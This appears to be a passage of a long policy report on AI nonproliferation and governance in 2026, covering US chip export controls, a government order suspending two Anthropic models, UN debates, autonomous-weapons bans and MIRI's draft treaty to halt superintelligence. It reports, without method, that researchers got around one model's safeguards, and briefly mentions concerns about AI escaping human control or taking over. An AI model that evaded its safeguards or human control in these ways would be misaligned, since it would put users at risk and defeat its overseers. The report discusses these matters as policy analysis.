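- *AI security* means making public models hard to misuse, through filters, identity checks on customers, compulsory government testing and legal liability for developers.

This case for denial rests on the claim that attackers have the advantage. An engineered pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and the software that runs power grids and water systems may go unpatched for years. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that technology which favours defenders should spread widely. They also call nonproliferation a way to buy time for society to prepare, which brings them closer to critics of nonproliferation such as Helen Toner.

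They differ sharply from Dodge and Hochberg on China. They think it implausible that American companies could keep secrets from a superpower. Trying to do so would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would rather persuade Beijing to guard its own chips, as Washington helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse. The two governments would then cooperate on denying the technology to others while competing in other areas.

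The last part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is about competitiveness. The West depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, and the paper argues that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's. It recommends domestic chip factories, a drone supply chain free of Chinese parts, and easier visas for AI scientists. It also says that armed forces should adopt AI quickly but require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, and that AI agents should have legal duties, such as taking reasonable care, but no rights for the foreseeable future.

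### How American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American controls on chip exports. Exporters of controlled chips apply for a licence, and the decision depends on what the chip can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The standard of review also matters a great deal. Applicants should expect to be refused under a "presumption of denial", while officials weigh each application under case-by-case review.

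Since 2022 Washington has expanded its export controls in several rounds, aimed mainly at China, but it has also loosened them. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that would have capped chip exports country by country and extended export controls to model weights. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

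The January rule covers chips below two thresholds. One is a score of 21,000 for total processing performance, which combines the number of operations per second with their precision. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both. The exporter must also show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for the product, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them;
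- total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment before it leaves;
- the buyer will screen remote users and keep out prohibited ones.

A company that had shipped 100,000 units of a chip to American customers could therefore send at most 50,000 to China and Macau. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

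In November the American government tightened the rules again by restricting the overseas chip rentals that had been open to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. Data centres now need a licence for controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, because of the risk of diversion, but qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

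The January and November rules conflict because keeping a lead and denying rivals the technology call for different policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the January sales as consistent with American technological superiority. Selling a rival last year's chips can preserve a lead if the seller keeps the best ones, and it earns money. But it makes little sense as a way to deny the technology, because enough older chips can still train a powerful model.

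### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to a running AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, a letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

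Everyone lost access, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow and said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no frontier company could release anything if every such flaw led to a recall.

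#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, immediately and confidentially, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for an order that applies to all foreigners.

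The government relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to reach foreigners inside the United States. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

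The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He thought the government could plausibly claim control over weights, and arguably over outputs that would help someone build a controlled item such as hacking software. He found a ban on all foreign use harder to justify, and thought the case for it would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. On 23 June a legal technology company sued over the order.

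#### How it ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

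Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about serious misuse, and provide computing power for official testing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. The scale is based on how much capability a failure unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

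The order showed that the US government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which no government could do to a model with public weights. It is much less clear whether this denied anyone a dangerous capability. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it says government researchers also judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. An agreed severity scale and a clear threshold for intervention might have settled the matter without a shutdown, and the parties began developing both afterwards.

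### China's controls and China's models

China has begun to write its own denial rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

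With the June order, Washington tried to control who could use a model that never left American servers, while Beijing's draft would control transfers of the model itself and leave remote use alone. The Chinese approach avoids the question of whether a model's answer to a foreign user is an export. It also leaves room for Chinese companies to keep publishing models and winning foreign customers.

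Some of those customers are American. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

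This reverses denial by keeping a rival's technology out instead of keeping one's own in. The evidence casts doubt on the claim that the leader sets the terms. American companies have the strongest models, yet a business choosing software may care more about price and control than about small gains in performance. The proposed remedy also conflicts with denial, because an American open-weight model good enough to win those businesses back would be free for anyone in China, Russia or Iran to download.

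### What the position accepts and what it refuses

Those who want to keep a lead in AI can still accept some limits. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

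These limits suit a government that distrusts treaties. They apply to American companies whatever China does, and Washington can change them at any time. For the same reasons, they give China no reason to slow down. Their effect on the companies will depend on the standards and on what happens when an auditor finds a problem.

The US government has refused to let a supplier limit how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert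 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government's refusal rests on a serious principle. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and no army wants to find during a war that a contractor has changed how its software behaves. But the word "lawful" offers little protection where the law is unsettled, as it is for autonomous weapons. Supporters of a lead could accept a firmer limit without losing much. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI in command systems and cyber operations, still insist on human oversight of key military decisions. The dispute also does practical harm, because the American lead depends on a handful of companies, and the government has now blacklisted one of them and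 switched off its best models.

### Whether denial defeats itself

A country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make its own. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the entire budget of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. Washington relaxed its export rules in January, but *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes Sacks's claim that China was rejecting the H200. If so, Beijing would rather protect its own chipmakers than depend on a supplier that might cut it off again.

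Controls are only partly responsible for this, since China was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022 and would want its own supply under any American policy. Controls can realistically only delay China, and the length of the delay depends partly on how much smugglers get through. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all, but that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. Even Dodge and Hochberg's figures imply that the chokepoints will weaken considerably within a decade. A temporary lead could be valuable if the leader used it to make its systems safe and to negotiate while it still had something to offer. Dodge and Hochberg would use the lead to develop AI faster, and the United States would then face a rival that had its own supply chain, without any agreement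 between them.

The burden on allies is harder to excuse, because denial depends on them. Allies control many of the inputs that Dodge and Hochberg want to restrict, and the two expect Washington to press allied governments to withhold them. Yet The Spectator's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) criticises the June order for cutting off users in London, Tokyo and Berlin as completely as users in China or Iran. Under the November rule, a Singaporean company may need a licence for chips that an American-owned data centre in the same city can buy without one. Because nobody can switch off an open-weight model, foreign customers who fear another sudden shutdown have good reason to choose a Chinese one.

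Washington could reduce the damage by exempting trusted foreign buyers, much as the Commerce Department did for selected American organisations on 26 June. That would probably be worth doing, though officials would have to check every exempt buyer, and each one would add to the risk of chips or access leaking.

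## The case for wide access and stronger defences

When the US government switched off Anthropic's best models in June 2026, customers in London and Tokyo lost them too. Many governments do not want their access to AI to depend on another country's permission. They object to denial on grounds of fairness and sovereignty, and they argue that a few states or firms should not have a monopoly on AI. Other critics object on practical grounds. They think dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do, so the time before they arrive should be spent building defences. Both groups oppose long-term restriction, but only the first treats wide access as a goal in itself.

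### Fairness and sovereignty

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said in closing that AI governance had to address the needs of developing countries and prevent a new divide.

China has offered to lead efforts to widen access to AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use the technology. The organization was still a proposal when Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

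Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing wants to slow everyone else down, but there is a simpler commercial motive. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and an organisation that helps poorer countries adopt AI would bring those models more users. The offer could still be valuable to those countries, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing later decides, provided it has the chips and engineers to run it.

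Russia took a similar message to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. In November 2026 the committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian newspapers reported 42 abstentions. The draft, which leaves out military uses, would confirm the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how AI can serve development. Its drafters stressed that AI must not be the monopoly of chosen states or companies, according to Aleshin's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026).

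Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt and India among the draft's other supporters. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov as saying that these countries wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western governments of using tricks to put off important decisions.

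Many of the objections were about procedure. The European Union complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States objected to the content, saying the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. A state could hold any of these views and still want developing countries to have AI, so the vote is a poor measure of how many governments support wide access. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but its resolution would not bind states.

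Developing states want more than access to finished AI products. Cuba wanted them to have a meaningful role in creating AI and setting rules for it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Mexico voted for the draft but called for respect for the mandates of the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, which the Assembly set up partly to bridge digital divides. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

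Zambia's complaint shows that access in practice requires chips, electricity and skilled people, which a resolution does not supply. Diplomats usually leave this out when they make the fairness argument.

The fairness argument is also much stronger for sharing some capabilities than others. A health ministry could gain a lot from a good general-purpose model. It would gain very little from one that could help a novice make smallpox, and its own population would be in danger if somebody used the model that way. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers states access to peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for giving up the dangerous ones. A similar bargain for AI would probably need richer states to pay for much of that access.

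### A shared programme for middle powers

Middle powers could also build advanced AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that these countries, which it calls "bridge powers", do so together.

Abecassis and colleagues think such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. Relying on American or Chinese models exposes them to data theft, worse terms of trade or a sudden loss of service. Avoiding those models could leave them behind economically and militarily. The plan appeared in November 2025, and the American order seven months later showed that the fear of a cut-off was realistic.

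The authors accept that free open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial purposes, but they expect security agencies to press for an end to such releases as the models become more dangerous. Licences can also restrict how the models are used. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications.

The authors project the cost of keeping up by extending past growth rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for the computing clusters that run them:

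| Projected cost (billions of US dollars) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These are prices for a single run and a single cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations and list higher estimates, including Amodei's expectation that runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Still, a group of rich countries could afford such sums. The European Union alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028.

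The shortage of chips is more serious. By the count Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. Five planned European gigafactories would each hold more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027, which would be a large improvement if they opened on time. But Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

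The paper notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It argues that good salaries, powerful computers and a responsible mission could "call home" a large proportion of them. But the count includes everyone born elsewhere who has since settled in America, so it is better evidence of where researchers grew up than of where they would be willing to move.

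For these reasons, the plan is more convincing as a way to stay near the front than as a way to reach it. The authors concede that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese investment in the short term, and rely on cleverer methods to make up the difference. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the best models while spending less. But the leading companies can use clever methods too, and have far more chips to run them on.

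The programme would also depend on American chips, as its proponents acknowledge. This is still better than depending on hosted models, because a supplier can cut off a hosted model within hours but can't easily take back chips already in a European data centre. Even if the partnership never caught up, its members would at least have better datasets, more computing power and officials who understood the technology.

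How far such a programme would widen access depends on whether its founders choose to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, which the proposal leaves to them. If only members could use the models, most developing countries would be no better off. According to the proposal, however, members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology than a single state would to withhold it alone. The programme would have mixed effects on careful management. It would add another developer that would have to consent to any pause, but that developer would answer to several governments.

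### Toner's argument for using the time before AI spreads

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, set out the practical objection to denying access to AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). Her objection has little to do with who deserves AI. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. She also agrees that some people will try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. She disagrees only with the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the sole way to manage the danger.

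Toner distinguishes two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. Training them takes more and more computing power, so a government that wants to monitor them can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. The other is a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. Once a model has reached that level, the cost of matching it falls dramatically. Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

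Preventing misuse means restricting a fixed capability, so it gets harder every year. Toner imagines nuclear weapons that need ever less uranium, at ever lower enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

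The nuclear regime required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which attributes what success the regime had to a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient for AI that runs on local hardware.

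Toner criticises opponents of nonproliferation who argue only that it would fail, because that argument does nothing to deal with attackers. She proposes using what she calls the **adaptation buffer**, the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in a leading model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. During that period governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare.

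Preparing for cyberattacks might mean training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Preparing for biological attacks might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these examples only as a sketch.

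Toner would also make the buffer longer. Better forecasts would start it earlier, and developers can help with these by testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Limited restrictions would make it end later, and she values the practice of keeping the strongest new models private for the months or years until openly available equivalents appear. She therefore accepts some nonproliferation, as long as its purpose is to delay.

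This leaves her closer to some of her opponents than her title suggests. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but when she presses other supporters, she often finds that they want a delay of a year or two. They also often worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. She thinks they lose credibility when they talk about terrorism instead because it sounds more respectable.

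She acknowledges limits to her argument. It does not apply to frontier targets, so she thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build the largest clusters. It also does not cover AI takeover, because people have experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than they are. Rapid progress could produce several new threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

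The case for wide access is strongest where defences keep working as AI improves. A good mask, for example, protects its wearer from a pathogen no matter which AI model helped design the pathogen. The case is weaker where defenders must fix millions of separate systems before attackers reach them, and may have only months to do so.

Others who reject the nuclear framework also favour ordinary defensive work. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the framework distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the problem will look more like preventing fraud than guarding uranium. On that view, whether the systems in use can withstand misuse matters more than whether adversaries can get computing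 power.

### Whether defenders can repair things fast enough

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They therefore want to reform institutions. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

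If they are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, this only partly helps resilience. Society gets more time before AI has large effects, but organisations will also be slow to adopt defences. A hospital has to find money, test new software and train its staff, while a small group of criminals can simply start using a better model.

Software repair is the best available test of this, because AI has already made one part of the work much faster. A model can search code for flaws and check whether an attack works. The software's maintainers then have to confirm the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers for this work. Users then have to install the fix.

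Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, only about 4% had a recorded fix.

This bottleneck matters because attackers can exploit weaknesses quickly. EconoTimes reports that a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours. The adaptation buffer for a new hacking capability may last months, but defenders may have only a day once an attacker finds a particular flaw.

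Defenders reply that a ledger records one moment in a long process, and that maintainers may not have got to the newer reports yet. They add that most flaws never lead to an attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. Some companies can also repair software very quickly. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

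The first reply is reasonable and can be checked against later counts. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700 or fewer. Microsoft's record shows that repair can speed up, but a volunteer who maintains a free program lacks Microsoft's large paid staff and its ability to send updates straight to customers' computers.

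The record is therefore a reason to spend more on repair and to judge defensive programmes by how many fixes reach users. It also supports Toner's case for some delay, because maintainers who can use a powerful model before the public does can at least start on the backlog before attackers have the same tool.

Poorer countries would probably benefit least from such a head start, since they have less money to replace old equipment or hire security staff. They can download a model for free, but they have to pay to defend a hospital or a power grid against other people's models. Governments that want AI to be available to everyone would also have to help pay for those defences.

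## The case for binding prohibitions

Defences and staged testing both let developers build a dangerous system, provided someone manages the risk. Some people think this is too weak for certain systems and want treaties to forbid them, either because a single failure could be impossible to repair or because any use would be wrong. Two detailed proposals concern autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

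### What the weapons campaigners would ban

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations and academic partners. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Both want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC stresses that it is not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

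The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that a person activates and that later strike when their sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not contain any AI. Landmines meet the definition, as do some missile defences. A drone that merely navigates by itself does not, and neither does software that suggests targets to a commander.

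The first ban would cover weapons whose behaviour and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects many weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, to fall into this group. Stop Killer Robots describes much the same group as weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as a weapon that could change its type of target during a mission without human approval.

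In Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), meaningful human control means that a person can make a moral and legal judgement about an attack's effects and is responsible for them. This does not require a person to approve every strike, but it does require the user to understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate, and to be able to limit how long and how far it operates. The weapon must also be predictable and reliable. The ICRC reaches a similar position from existing law, arguing that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which they can do only if the possible strikes are few.

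The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how well humans control the weapons. The ICRC's main reason is the practical one that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated, making it illegal to attack that soldier. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2025) objects morally, calling it "digital dehumanisation" to reduce people to data and kill them on that basis.

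For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants rules that:

- allow only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, because a bus that soldiers borrowed this morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon;
- limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it can strike;
- keep it away from places where civilians are present;
- require a human supervisor who can intervene and switch it off or, where that is not feasible, a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

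Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, so the rules would mainly stop current practice from loosening. That should make the rules easier to accept. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare manufacturers costly redesigns.

### Where the weapons ban is weak

Many states must already check that new weapons are lawful. The ICRC thinks these reviews are not enough, because governments disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and because a weapon that learns can change after its review.

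It also argues that bans work best before anyone has fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. But autonomous weapons are already in use, so landmines are a closer precedent. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The number of victims then fell greatly. The ICRC attributes the remaining mines to military powers that will not give them up before their adversaries do. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably also save many lives but fail to bind some of the states that most want the weapons.

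A harder problem is that the definition excludes software that suggests targets, even though Stop Killer Robots cites reports of Israel's use of such software in Gaza as a warning about the erosion of human control. A government could comply with the treaty by having an officer approve each suggestion after a few seconds. The law of armed conflict would still require the officer to exercise real judgement, but the proposed bans would add nothing to that duty.

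The ban on targeting people also has an awkward boundary, because a weapon that targets tanks kills their crews. This hardly affects the ICRC's argument about mistakes, since a tank is much easier to classify than a person, but it is more of a problem for the argument from dignity, because the crews die by the same automated process.

Governments have not accepted even the core of the proposal. The ICRC points out in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft text governments were considering that August contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered the text good enough to start negotiations, but in November governments agreed only to continue discussions until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

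### A draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues for a halt because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. A regulator's licence would therefore be little evidence that a system was safe. In a 2023 survey that the proposal cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI considers a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. It also doubts that defences would be enough, for much the same reasons as Hendrycks and colleagues.

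The draft counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* gives these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a monitored facility |

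These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale without a special exemption.

The limit on clusters makes sense alongside the limits on training. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them could complete 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to complete 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster therefore poses little threat at first. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and the same cluster could train it in about a week.

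For this reason the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and forbid the rest, while allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would forbid funding, teaching or publishing banned research. It would also let inspectors track where former AI researchers live and work.

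MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers. It argues that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, people would live under the restrictions for decades to prevent a danger that might have left time for gentler measures. The halt would last until researchers had, among other things, a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

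#### Whether the limits are in the right place

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to bans on any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a court could not apply such a rule until it was too late. It argues that the law should instead set clear thresholds for the steps that come before the harm, as nuclear treaties did. MIRI's draft largely meets this objection. The earlier version of the draft defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but it treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would only have to prove how much computing power somebody used.

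The research ban has no such number. It covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a researcher may not know whether a method does that until they try it. A specialist division would rule on doubtful cases, which helps more with planned projects than with accidental discoveries.

The draft may also have become outdated since November 2025. MIRI wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and warned that a later halt would need more invasive controls on running models as well as training them. By September 2026, Amodei believed that self-improvement was already under way across the industry. Inspectors might now have to distinguish models doing forbidden research from models doing ordinary programming. The draft forbids using monitored chips for banned research, but its main limits apply to training and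 would not cover research done by models that are already trained. Public weights make the problem worse, since anyone who has downloaded a capable model can start from that model.

### A treaty that allows development under conditions

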